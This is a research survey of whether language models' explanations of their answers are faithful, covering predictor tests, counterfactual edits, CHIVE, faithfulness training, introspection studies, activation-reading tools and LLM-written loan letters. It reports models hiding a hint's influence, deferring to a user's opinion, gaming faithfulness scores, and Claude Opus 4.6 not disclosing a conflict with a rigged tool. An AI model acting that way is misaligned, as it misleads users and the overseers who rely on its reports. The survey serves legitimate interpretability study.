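Mayne and colleagues tested whether a model's own explanation helps a predictor more than another model's would. They replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer, and they excluded predictors from either family. The models' own explanations did better in every family, by between 1.7 percentage points of NSG for Gemma and 4.3 for GPT-5. The researchers take this as evidence that models know something about themselves that an outsider can't work out.

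The advantage of a model's own explanations is consistent but small compared with the total gain. For the GPT-5 models, NSG was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with borrowed ones. Across the five families, borrowed explanations produced 88% to 95% of the gain from a model's own. Most of what the predictors learned was therefore not specific to the model being predicted, and may have been closer to general reasons why anyone might give that answer about that patient.

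Without explanations, the predictors expected the model's answer to change far too often. When the answer stayed the same, one predictor, GPT-OSS-20B, wrongly forecast a change 35.4% of the time, and explanations cut this to 18.2%. Mayne and colleagues rightly count this as a real benefit. A sceptic could reply that almost any confident paragraph supporting an answer would make a predictor less likely to expect a different one next time.

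Stronger predictors also gained less. Accuracy rose from 65.0% to 76.9% for Qwen 3 32B, but only from 79.4% to 84.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. These gains work out to an NSG of about 34% for Qwen and 23% for Gemini.

All five predictors were language models, so these figures don't measure what a lay person would learn. A language model processes every word, can interpret terms like "ST segment", and may reason in similar ways to the model it is predicting. A patient might miss an important phrase, or might use common sense that the predictors lack. NSG measures how much useful information a capable reader can extract from an explanation. Researchers would need to repeat the test with lay people as predictors to find out how much of that information reaches the public.

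For the Qwen models, whose full reasoning traces are available, the explanations written for users gave higher NSG than the traces did, which is mildly encouraging for ordinary users. The traces averaged 722 words and the explanations 135, so the useful parts of the traces may have been harder to find. Young found that final answers mentioned planted hints much less often than traces did, but Mayne and colleagues had explicitly asked their models for an explanation.

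### Asking what would change the answer

A user can also ask a model to predict what change would alter its answer. Suppose a model rates a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 as being at high risk of heart disease. His doctor asks what would have to be different for the rating to be low, and the model replies that a reading of 110 would be enough. This kind of explanation is unusually easy to check, because anybody can enter the new reading and see whether the answer changes. The check is more reliable in a fresh conversation, because the model may simply stay consistent with its earlier replies in the same one.

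Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, ran this check on seven models. They chose simple problems, such as judging from age and education alone whether someone earns more than $50,000. Age and education had only 1,920 combinations, so the researchers could ask about all of them and find the smallest change that would actually alter each answer.

When asked for any change that would alter their answer, the models nearly always supplied one that worked, but it was usually far larger than necessary. OpenAI's o3 succeeded every time on all three problems. In one, it had to say how a house would need to differ for o3 to value it above $1.5 million. In 46% of cases it proposed the biggest house the rules allowed, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. That explanation is true, but it doesn't show how much the house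 would have to change before o3 valued it above $1.5 million.

The researchers then asked for the smallest change that would alter the model's answer, and the models now often suggested changes that were too small. On the income problem, the share of suggestions that altered the answer fell from an average of 97% to 36%. Across the three problems, the models found the smallest change that worked about 15% of the time, and no model did so more than 32% of the time on any problem. In the heart example, the doctor would often get a blood pressure reading that didn't change the model's verdict.

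The failures don't seem to come from unstable answers. When the researchers reworded the income question in 50 ways for Llama 3.3 70B, 91.4% of its failed suggestions failed under every wording. Poor arithmetic can't explain the failures either, since o3 always picked the closest of several alternatives in a separate test but still usually failed the main test.

In 30 reasoning traces, a DeepSeek model often wrote about the system making the predictions as if that system were a separate program it could not consult, and it never considered what its own answer would be. Telling it to predict its own answers raised its success rate only from 21% to 23%.

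The results in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* look much better, at least for large models. With a plain prompt, the largest Llama and Qwen models wrote edits that reversed their own answers between 82% and 94% of the time. But the answers in this study were easier to reverse. One task was to edit a film review so that the model would judge it positive instead of negative. In the study's example, the model changed the description of the film from "dull, predictable" to "engaging, enjoyable", which worked, as any reader could have guessed. The study measured how close the edits stayed to the original text but didn't test whether a smaller edit would have worked, so it doesn't contradict the 2025 findings.

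It also tested asking each model to list the words behind its answer before editing only those words. This made the explanations look more like a person's without making them much more accurate about the model. On average over ten models and two tasks, the share of edits that fell on words people had marked as important rose from 40% to 46%. The share that reversed the answer went from 62% to 63%, and was 65% when the model simply kept its earlier answer in view.

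### CHIVE

Most of these tests use neat, artificial questions. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, looked instead for odd behaviour in realistic conversations. Their system, developed through Anthropic's fellowship programme, is called CHIVE, for Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits. It has four steps:

1. The model under study answers tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from records of real conversations with chatbots. It answers each prompt 30 times.
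2. A second model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and flags anything unexpected.
3. An AI agent investigates the cause. It makes between 5 and 15 edits to the prompt, collects new responses to each version and measures how often the behaviour occurs.
4. Another model reviews the experiments and judges how well they support the resulting explanation.

In one case, Gemma 3 27B was explaining a short computer program with a function that returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. In 26 of 30 responses, Gemma wrote that the numbers would run from 2 to 9. The programmer had named the function's two inputs "max" and "min". When the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30 responses. Gemma had apparently relied on the names instead of following the arithmetic.

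In another case, a model turned a light-hearted comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". When the agent changed "I'm hooked on" to "I love", the story remained a comedy. Few users would suspect that such a small difference in wording mattered.

A complete investigation costs about $1 to $2, so outside researchers can afford to use the method. But a language model writes the explanations, and Karvonen and colleagues think many are incomplete or partly wrong. They therefore use only the measured effects of the edits to build claims that a particular edit would change how often a particular behaviour occurs. They count a claim as true if the edit shifted the rate by at least 50 percentage points and false if it shifted it by 15 or less. The false claims are still plausible, because the agent had thought each one worth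 testing.

The researchers then tested whether tools that read a model's activations could help someone judge these claims. Claude Opus 4.8 read the conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In other trials, it could also consult one of three such tools, but none of them improved its estimates. The tools didn't help GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro either, and an overnight search by Claude Fable 5 for better prompts and settings didn't change the result.

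The tools usually detected both the feature that the agent had edited and the behaviour, but the conversation given to the predictor already showed both. The predictor needed evidence of whether one had caused the other, and the tool that describes activations in prose stated such a link for only 0.6% of the true claims.

In a blog post about the work, Karvonen and colleagues warn against reading too much into this. Anyone who can run the model can check a CHIVE claim by trying the edit, but companies use these tools mainly where no such check exists, for example to see whether a model suspected it was being tested without saying so. Most of the behaviours were also simple, such as coding slips and strange turns in stories, and more sophisticated behaviour might leave clearer signs inside the model.

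The predictors could only read activations, not alter them, and some effects may be impossible to foresee without running the experiment, so nobody knows the highest possible score. Even so, the researchers conclude that causal claims based on these tools are only suggestive for now. This conclusion doesn't favor Anthropic, which uses the tools in its published safety assessments.

### Why one run is not enough

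CHIVE's 30 responses to each prompt matter because a model's answers vary between runs. Suppose a behaviour occurs in half of a model's responses and an edit has no effect on it. Somebody who runs each version once will still see a difference half the time. If the behaviour occurs at rate p before the edit and rate q after it, two single runs will differ with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Even when both rates are 10%, the runs will differ 18% of the time.

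A single comparison can also miss a strong effect. A tester who made one comparison would have about an 84% chance (26/30 × 29/30) of seeing Gemma's error with the old names and not with the new ones. About one in six such testers would therefore have missed one of the clearest effects the researchers describe.

Thirty responses reduce this problem but don't remove it. If the true rate is 50% both before and after an edit, the two measured rates will typically differ by about 13 percentage points by chance. A shift of 15 points could easily be noise, but a shift of 50 points almost certainly isn't. When Karvonen and colleagues needed cheaper data for training models, they used ten responses per prompt, which raises the typical chance difference to about 22 points.

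Some behaviour is too unstable for any explanation to predict. A minor change to a prompt might rename a story's heroine from Sarah to Anna for no apparent reason. The researchers excluded such cases from their main results. They report that including them wouldn't change their conclusions, but excluding them leaves the collection with fewer unpredictable cases than everyday use.

The NSG study collected only one answer to each question, so some of the unfaithfulness it measured is variation between runs. Mayne and colleagues ran two of the models repeatedly to estimate how much. Always predicting the model's most likely answer would give an NSG of 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The actual scores were about 35% for both, so variation accounts for only part of the shortfall.

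They add that a perfectly faithful explanation would indicate when the model might have answered differently, and that they never saw one that did. A user who asks only once can't tell from the model's reasons that a second attempt might have produced the opposite answer with equally good reasons.

### Training models to explain themselves

If researchers can score explanations, they can also train models to raise the score. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward a model's reasoning trace when it allows a second model, the simulator, to predict the answer to a changed question. If x, r and y are the original question, trace and answer, x′ is the changed question and y′ is the model's answer to it, the score is:

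F = 1 if g(x, r, y, x′) = y′, and 0 otherwise

Here g is the simulator's prediction. A trace gets more weight in training if it turned a wrong prediction right or a right one wrong, compared with what the simulator would have predicted from the answer alone. When a trace fails, the model rewrites it. For questions with planted hints, the model is told to state openly that the hint influenced it. Training then makes the successful traces more likely and the failed ones less likely.

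In tests with planted hints, the changed question is the original with the hint removed. Hase and Potts measure success with the geometric mean of two rates, √(a × b), where a is the share of hint-driven answers that the simulator detects and b is the share of other answers that it correctly identifies as not hint-driven. A model that attributed every answer to the hint would score zero on b and therefore zero overall. On four sets of questions, training raised GPT-OSS-120B's score by 31 to 48 points. On one set, detection rose from 12% to 87%, with fewer than 3% false alarms. For another model, training worked far better than asking it for faithful reasoning.

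In one of Hase and Potts's examples, a user asks whether it was a big deal that a woman ate the doughnut her husband was saving for breakfast, and adds that they think it wasn't. Before training, the model's trace gave reasons why eating the doughnut was a minor matter and didn't mention the user's opinion. After training, the trace contained an argument that the act was inconsiderate and the answer should be "yes", followed by a statement that the model would adjust its response to fit the user's perspective. The final answer was "no" both times. Hase and Potts say that they reward openness about an influence, not resistance to it. A user who could read the second trace would at least know that the model's answer deferred to their opinion.

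The results on ordinary questions were much weaker. For these, a model wrote the changed versions, for instance by replacing "most" with "least" or asking about a different substance. The simulator's accuracy rose by about 2 points, but did not rise on MMLU, the exam collection that many hint tests use. On two of the four other sets, accuracy improved because the model's answers became easier to predict without the trace, so the reasoning was no more informative than before. The training did not transfer between hints and ordinary questions. It raised a large Qwen model's score from 34% to 72% on hints that argued for an option, but only from 53% to 57% on hints that argued against one.

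*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to explanations that a model writes after its answer. In one example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model answers that he did so to be helpful. When the researchers insert the word "secretly", the model answers that he wanted to take the credit. Because the answer changed, training rewards the explanation if it mentions the secrecy. If the answer had stayed the same, training would have rewarded the explanation for leaving the word out.

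The researchers score a model by the correlation between whether an inserted factor changed its answer and whether its explanation mentioned that factor. For inserted words, training raised this correlation from near zero to 0.54 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.40 for Qwen3 8B. The paper reports higher scores for inserted opinions, such as a teacher's view of the right answer, but it gives identical figures for two training methods, which may be an error.

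The other method taught the models to say yes or no when asked whether an inserted word had changed their answer. They became fairly good at this, but they still didn't mention the word in their explanations and often wrote that it hadn't affected them.

Karvonen and colleagues used CHIVE's experiments to train two Qwen models on yes-or-no questions about whether an edit would change their behaviour. Both improved on new investigations, including some from a different source of conversations, and on planted hints, which weren't part of their training. The training transferred more broadly than Hase and Potts found, perhaps because CHIVE's examples are so varied. The trained models did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 did from reading the same conversations. But a correct yes or no only helps someone who already suspects the right cause, and lay users usually need the explanation to tell them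 the cause.

### Explanations that only satisfy the measure

Training a model to raise a score can produce explanations that score higher without being more faithful. The simplest ways to do this would be to mention every possible influence or none. Both training studies guard against these, and Cheah and colleagues balanced their data so that either habit would give a correlation of zero. They also found no sign that the models had started copying out the question, which would guarantee a mention of the right word. The explanations did become shorter, especially when the model judged that the inserted word hadn't mattered, which leaves less room for error but also gives the reader less information.

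A model can also raise its score by changing its answers, as happened on two of the question sets used by Hase and Potts. The same may have happened in the study by Cheah and colleagues, who recorded before training which words changed the model's answers and didn't update the record afterwards. If the model's decisions shifted towards the old record during training, its score would rise even if its explanations were no more honest, as the researchers acknowledge. Users might well benefit from a more predictable model, but they wouldn't be getting better explanations.

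Alternatively, models may learn to report only a particular kind of influence. The rewriting step used by Hase and Potts supplies traces that state that the model followed a hint. The trained models rarely reported following a hint when they hadn't, so these reports were informative. But the weak results on ordinary questions and on hints against an option suggest that the models hadn't learned to report their reasons in general. Developers could easily train a model to pass the best-known hint tests while its explanations about a user's lease remain almost as uninformative as before.

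Mayne and colleagues suggest that developers could use NSG as a training target. Models would then learn to write explanations that help other language models predict their answers, so a high score would no longer be independent evidence of faithfulness. An outsider would have to test the trained model with different predictors and with questions changed in new ways.

The choice of predictor can determine whether explanations appear helpful or misleading in a test. Karvonen and colleagues also trained their models to write full explanations, using CHIVE's explanations as examples. On new cases, the models' explanations made confident, specific claims that were often wrong, so they misled strong predictors, though they still helped weak ones.

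## Whether a model has access to its own reasons

A model's own explanations predict its behaviour slightly better than explanations taken from other models, so it may have information about itself that outsiders don't. But this doesn't show whether the explanation a model gives when a user asks about an answer draws on whatever produced that answer or is only a guess, like an onlooker's.

### Why an explanation may not be a record

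A language model writes an explanation in the same way as it writes an answer. It processes all the text so far, adds one small piece (a token) and starts again. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, express this as:

Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ)

Here Sₖ is the text after k rounds, M is the model, and ⊕ means "add to the end". Only the text carries information from one round to the next.

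Levy and colleagues describe a thought experiment in which you work on a problem written on a whiteboard. Your memory resets every ten seconds, and before each reset you can add one word to the board. You would write down the intermediate results you needed later, perhaps in private abbreviations, and leave out the mental steps that produced them. A visitor who took the board for a full account of your thinking would probably misread it.

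They make the same point with the Catalan numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. A program that computes 42 needs the five earlier numbers and writes each one down, but the rule that produces the next number isn't in the list. A second program could add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 when it reads them back. It would work just as well, but its notes would begin 11, 11, 12, 15, 24.

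This shows that a reasoning trace could help a model reach its answer without meaning what it appears to mean. Whether ordinary traces are like that is an empirical question, which Levy and colleagues seem too quick to treat as settled. Zaman and Srivastava found traces that omitted a hint but still helped shape the answer. The plain list of Catalan numbers can also be useful to a reader, since anyone who spotted a 6 where the 5 should be would know that the result would be wrong.

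The whiteboard story is also misleading in one respect. You would lose your earlier thoughts for good, but the model can recreate its earlier activations exactly in every round because they depend only on the text. So when a user asks "why?", the activations behind the answer are in principle available again, as long as the conversation still contains the text that led to that answer. Whether the model uses them when it writes its explanation is an open question.

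Barez, Wu and colleagues, in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2025), add a second argument, that a model computes many things at once, while a paragraph has to describe them one at a time. Given 24 ÷ 3, a model may recall the answer as a fact, recognise the eight times table and work out the division, all in parallel. If it then writes out a long division, it has described at most one of these methods. One method can also substitute for another, which may be why deleting a step from the written reasoning often leaves the answer unchanged.

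The standard example comes from Anthropic's 2025 work on circuit tracing, a method for following which parts of a model's computation contribute to its output. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one part of the computation estimates the sum while another finds the last digit, and together they give 95. Asked how it got the answer, Claude described the method taught in school, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the one. That method justifies the answer, but it isn't how Claude reached it, and Barez and colleagues point out that Claude's explanation left out its shortcuts entirely.

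A two-digit sum favours the sceptics, because the model can do it in a single round. Barez and colleagues acknowledge a more optimistic view, that on hard problems a model may need to write down intermediate steps, which makes the trace part of the computation. The whiteboard story implies this too. The written steps of a long tax calculation probably carry much more of the computation than Claude's account of carrying the one. When a model gives a one-word verdict on a heart patient and explains it afterwards, the case looks closer to the sum. Barez and colleagues also concede that the evidence from inside models comes mostly from small ones.

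Researchers still often take traces at face value. Barez and colleagues estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chain of thought treated it as a way to interpret the model. The share was higher in medicine (16 of 42 papers) and in work on autonomous systems such as self-driving cars (17 of 27). They report 25% for law, based on only four papers.

### The comparison with people

People are often wrong about their own reasons too. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. Shoppers preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered. The models in Turpin's study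 similarly favoured option A but gave other reasons for their answers.

Nisbett and Wilson suggested that people explain their own choices using general ideas about why anyone would make them, so an onlooker would give much the same reasons. That would fit the finding that a model's own explanations do slightly better than borrowed ones. It would also fit Claude's account of how it adds, since almost anyone would describe addition that way.

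Institutions don't simply accept what doctors and judges say about their decisions. So even if doctors and judges can't observe their own mental processes, that doesn't seem to excuse accepting a model's explanations unchecked. An appeal court checks a judge's justification by asking whether the written reasons support the decision. A tribunal hearing a discrimination claim may check the employer's report of its reasons by comparing how it treated other candidates, and this matters even when the employer sincerely believes the reason given.

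Human confabulation is a reason to check models' explanations too, and ordinary chatbot users have no appeal court or tribunal to do this for them. Models are easier to check in one way, because a tester can ask the same question 200 times with the options in different orders. Nisbett and Wilson could show the effect of position only across many shoppers, because nobody can erase a shopper's memory and ask again.

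### Training a model to describe itself

The best evidence that models can report on their own workings comes from models trained to do it. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, test for what they call privileged access. A model has it if, after training, it explains its own internals better than a different model trained for the same job. The researchers first established the right answers by examining or altering the model, then used tens of thousands of them as training examples. They set three tasks:

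- **Describing a feature.** A feature is a pattern in the activations that responds to a certain kind of input. If it responds to "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good description is "city names".
- **Predicting a transplant.** The researchers run the model on "Paris is the capital of" and on "Rome is the capital of", then copy some activations from the second run into the first. The explainer has to predict whether the answer changes, and to what.
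- **Predicting the effect of a hint.** The model sees a multiple-choice question with a line such as "Hint: B". The explainer has to predict whether the answer would change without the hint, and to what.

The scores for features measure similarity to a reference description, out of 100. The other scores are percentages of fully correct predictions.

| Task | Model explained | Same model, trained | Different model, trained | Same model, untrained |
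|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features | Llama 3.1 8B | 76.2 | 70.3 (Qwen3 8B) | 40.1 |
| Transplants | Qwen3 8B | 64.0 | 54.1 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 5.0 |
| Hints | Qwen3 8B | 83.4 | 58.1 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 8.9 |

The trained models beat the outsiders on every task, but training made a much bigger difference than whether the explainer was the same model it was explaining. Without training, Qwen predicted that removing the hint would change its answer in only 8.6% of cases, when it actually did in about half. These results show what models can learn to do, but they give no reason to believe an untrained model's account of itself. The explainer is also a retrained copy, so strictly speaking it describes the original model rather than itself.

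In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) reply that this kind of advantage follows from the architecture. Each model stores information in its own internal format. A copy of the model can read that format directly, but an outsider must translate it first, so the copy would do better even with no special insight into itself.

Some of Li and colleagues' own results support this reply. Two models closely related to Llama 3.1 8B described its features as well as it did, with scores of 77.0 and 77.1. A much larger Llama model did worse, but it improved after the researchers trained a component to translate the small model's activations. On whole activations, which were not part of the training, its score rose from 12.6 to 33.8, compared with 49.7 when the small model explained its own activations.

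The reply is less convincing for the hint task, where the gap was widest. In that task the explainer reads only text, so it doesn't have to translate another model's activations. Qwen may have succeeded by working out how it would answer the question without the hint. Discussing an earlier experiment, Singh and colleagues accept that this kind of self-simulation gives a model information about itself that outsiders lack, but they don't count it as introspection in the strong sense.

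The second condition is that the model must represent something about its own states and not merely be affected by them. A simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number grew too large, and its reports might be accurate even though it wouldn't be monitoring anything.

Singh and colleagues then re-examined two kinds of experiment that had seemed to show introspection. In the first, researchers had labelled texts according to a model's activations, and the model learned from examples to predict the labels. A simple classifier given only the input predicted the labels equally well, so the model could have done so without introspective access to its activations.

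The second kind came from Anthropic, which had reported that Claude could sometimes tell when researchers inserted a concept into its activations. Singh and colleagues couldn't test that version of Claude, but they saw the same pattern in Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B. The researchers then left the activations alone and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some concept, such as sushi. Both models still often reported an insertion. They couldn't tell the two kinds of manipulation apart even when given a third option, that somebody had manipulated the prompt. They had apparently noticed that something was odd without knowing what. Singh and colleagues conclude that introspection remains unproven, which is weaker than saying that models lack it.

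They regard a 2025 study by Dillon Plunkett and three colleagues as the best-controlled positive result. The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose flats, refrigerators and holidays for 100 invented people. Each person had random weights for five attributes, and the training data contained only their choices. When asked in a separate conversation how heavily each attribute counted, the models gave answers that correlated with the weights behind their choices at 0.54 and 0.50. The original models' guesses showed almost no correlation, which rules out common sense as the source. Practice at accurate reporting raised the correlations to about 0.75.

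The models may have been recalling a stored fact about their preferences instead of observing a decision as they made it. Public trust doesn't seem to require introspection in that stronger sense, since an accurate report of whether price drove a recommendation is useful however the model arrived at it. Accuracy is the more pressing problem, because a correlation of 0.54 leaves about 70% of the variation in the weights unexplained.

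### Turning activations into text

Researchers can also examine the model's activations instead of relying on its explanation. Activations are long lists of numbers, so recent tools use a language model to put them into words.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, train a copy of a model to answer questions about activations. They put placeholder symbols in front of a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" and insert an activation at each placeholder:

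h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

Here h is the copy's own activation at that point and v is the activation under study. The formula scales v to the same size as h before adding the two. The copy learns from about a million examples, including questions about a chatbot's hidden instructions and tasks where it predicts the words around a passage.

In one test, the oracle examined models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. It named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that looked inside the model. Karvonen and colleagues warn that oracles often guess wrongly, and because their training doesn't teach them to express uncertainty, they tend to answer even when their confidence is low.

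Oracles learn from questions whose answers researchers already know. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, remove that restriction by training two models together. The first, the verbalizer, turns an activation into a description. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. The reconstruction error is the squared distance between the original and the rebuilt version, and the score is the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

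FVE = 1 − (average reconstruction error) / (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

A reconstructor that always returned the average activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The finished systems score between 0.6 and 0.8.

Anthropic used this method when it tested Claude Opus 4.6 before release. In one case, a user gave Claude a sum whose answer is 491 and told it to use a code tool, which the testers had rigged to return 492. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on that answer, and circuit tracing supported this. A user who saw only Claude's reply would have assumed the number came from the tool.

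Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, a plain-language account of the method, states that the descriptions become more informative during training. The researchers' tests on three Claude models support this, but the rate of false claims was substantial and stayed roughly flat. Training rewards a description for helping the reconstructor, whether or not it is true. For example, one description of a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. This false claim may well reduce the reconstruction error, because it still points the reconstructor towards Korean history.

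The reconstructor doesn't reliably identify the false sentences either. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time, deleting a true claim increased the reconstructor's error more on average than deleting a false one, but the pattern was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true. They recommend trusting themes over details, and giving more weight to claims that recur at neighbouring points in the text. They could establish these rules only for claims about the text, which anyone can check against it. Users would most want to verify claims about what the model was thinking, but researchers have nothing to compare those claims with directly.

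Anthropic's verbalizers first learn to write ordinary summaries, so their early descriptions are already readable. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a 2026 post, reports that plausibility fell from 21% to 7.6% during training in systems that started with plausible descriptions. In systems that started with implausible ones, it rose only from 0.08% to 0.7%. The researchers don't call implausible descriptions false, because a strange description might still be true of the computation. If larger models behave the same way, the descriptions may be plausible more because of the starting point than because of training on the reconstruction score. Results on Anthropic's own tests improved with training, so this may not apply to Claude.

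NeuroFaith, a method that Milan Bhan and colleagues proposed in 2025, checks a model's explanation of its answer against the model's internal activations. It identifies the concepts the explanation mentions and tests whether the model's internal representations of them influenced the answer. Suppose a model has to name the capital of a singer's home country, and it explains that the singer is Canadian, so the capital is Ottawa. If the activations represent Canada and altering that representation changes the answer, that is evidence that the explanation is faithful. If the model reached Ottawa without using Canada, the explanation is unfaithful even though its facts are correct. The result depends on whether researchers have correctly identified the concept in the activations.

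### What a lay user gains

Ordinary chatbot users can't use these tools because they require access to the model's activations. Anthropic has released its method for several open models, but only the companies that run large commercial models can apply it to them. A company could display the results beside each answer. Li and colleagues hope that trained models will eventually explain themselves within the conversation, without a special interface, so that non-experts can benefit.

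The heart patient would then have an answer, an explanation and a description of the activations, all written by a language model. If the explanation cited cholesterol but the description kept mentioning age, the patient would have a useful warning. If the two agreed, the patient would still need to know how often such descriptions are right, and tools of this kind didn't improve predictions in the CHIVE experiments. Li and colleagues themselves insist on validating these explanations with more rigorous methods, such as experiments that change the input, when the stakes are high.

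## Explanations a language model writes about another system

When a language model explains another system's decision, there can be a full record of what produced that decision. Nobody has such a record for a language model's own answer, so tests of self-explanations have to be indirect. For a program that estimates a loan applicant's chance of approval, the record is the feature attribution, a set of numbers showing how much each input affected the estimate. If the bank refuses the loan, it may be legally required to give reasons, and a language model turns the numbers into a letter. An applicant who receives only the letter can't check it against the numbers, but the bank or an auditor can.

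### From numbers to a letter

The most widely used attribution method for this kind of data is SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations. It starts from the average estimate for all applicants and reveals one applicant's details to the program one at a time. The effect of a detail can depend on what the program already knows, so SHAP averages it over every possible order:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|!] × [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)]

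Here F is the set of all inputs, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out input i. f(S) is the program's average estimate when the inputs in S keep the applicant's values and the rest take other applicants' values. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i. The effects of all the inputs always add up to the difference between the applicant's estimate and the average estimate.

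Suppose the bank lends to anyone whose estimated chance is at least 0.50, and the record for one applicant looks like this:

| Input | Applicant's value | Effect on the chance of approval |
|---|---|---|
| Average for all applicants | | 0.60 |
| Income | €24,000 a year | −0.18 |
| Missed payments | 2 | −0.15 |
| Years in current job | 6 | +0.05 |
| Result for this applicant | | 0.32 |

An accurate letter could be quite short:

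> We put your chance of approval at 32%, and we require 50%. Compared with the average applicant, your income of €24,000 lowered it most, by 18 points. Your two missed payments lowered it by another 15. Your six years in your job raised it by 5.

A distorted letter could read just as smoothly:

> We put your chance of approval at 32%, and we require 50%. The main reason is your three missed payments, which suggest that you struggle to manage debt. Your six years in the same job and your neighbourhood also counted against you.

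Five checks against the record expose the errors:

| Check | Record | Distorted letter |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Years in job raised the chance | Years in job lowered it |
| Order of importance | Income, then missed payments | Missed payments first |
| Values | Two missed payments | Three missed payments |
| Invented causes | No information about neighbourhood | Neighbourhood counted against the applicant |
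| Omissions | Income had the largest effect | No mention of income |

The remark about struggling to manage debt passes all five checks because the record neither supports nor contradicts it. In *How good is my story?*, Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024) treat such remarks as assumptions and assess them separately from faithfulness. They tried to measure how believable the assumptions were by how predictable the wording was to a language model, but this didn't work for assumptions inside a full paragraph.

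Researchers can automate most of these checks. A language model reads the letter, without seeing the record, and lists the direction, rank and value given for each input. A simple program compares this list with the record. The usual score is the share of the letter's statements that are correct. The distorted letter covers two of the three recorded inputs and scores 50% for direction, 50% for values and 0% for rank. Leaving out income does not lower these scores, so omissions need a separate count. A vague letter also scores well on values, because a phrase like "your payment history" contains no figure to get wrong.

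### Early systems

Martens and colleagues described one of the first such systems, XAIstories, in *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (2023). They gave GPT-4 a prediction with either its SHAP values or a counterfactual, and asked it to write a story explaining the prediction. *Explingo* (2024), by Zytek and colleagues, added a component that grades each explanation. It uses GPT-4o to write the explanations and also gives it sample texts in the style the application needs.

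Much of the early evidence was about whether people liked the explanations. *Don't Just Translate, Agitate* (2025) cites a comparison with 20 users, who preferred prose to charts of SHAP values because they found it easier to understand and more informative. This supports sending people letters instead of charts, but the same users would probably have liked the distorted letter above too.

### How often the prose distorts the numbers

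In *A Two-Stage LLM Framework for Accessible and Verified XAI Explanations*, Mermigkis, Metaxakis and colleagues (2026) counted the errors language models make when they explain another system's predictions and haven't been prompted to make mistakes. They used three fairly small open-weight models and five prediction tasks, including incomes, diamond prices and the mood of film reviews. They checked the texts by hand and found errors in 22% of those from GPT-OSS-20B, 32.5% from a DeepSeek model and 41% from a Qwen model. For three of the five tasks, the texts explained which inputs mattered to the system in general, not why it made a particular decision.

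A second language model then reviewed each text. Qwen reviewed the 940 texts from GPT-OSS and caught most of the 209 faulty ones. The number caught is 164 in the paper's text, but its results table implies 182, which would leave 27 faulty texts among the 740 that Qwen accepted. DeepSeek reviewed the same texts and caught only 9 of the faulty ones. A company could therefore advertise that a second model verifies its explanations even if that model catches very few of the faulty ones.

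*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) describes a system that checks each draft for specific errors instead of giving a general verdict. It reports which inputs have the wrong rank, direction or value, and the language model then rewrites the text. The best version, which used Claude Sonnet 4.5, cut the number of unfaithful texts by 90% in three rounds. This is a much better result than anyone has obtained for self-explanations in general, but the method requires a table of right answers.

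In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van Den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) built systems to predict loan defaults, staff departures and students' failures, and treated each unfavourable prediction as a refusal or a similar penalty. Five language models then explained 100 of these decisions from each of four datasets. The table shows the results for the loan data, which come from Germany in the 1970s. The first three columns are percentages of the explanations' statements, and the last is the share of the three most influential inputs that the explanations mentioned.

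| Model | Values correct | Direction correct | Order correct | Top inputs mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.0% | 84.0% | 99.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 92.7% | 93.0% | 100% |
| Mistral Large | 90.0% | 81.0% | 72.3% | 98.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 96.1% | 60.5% | 74.0% | 94.7% |
| Ministral 14B | 91.7% | 67.8% | 70.3% | 91.0% |

The models copied figures fairly well but often got the direction wrong. With about three reasons per letter, Claude's score implies roughly six wrong directions per 100 letters, and GPT-4o mini's implies an average of more than one per letter.

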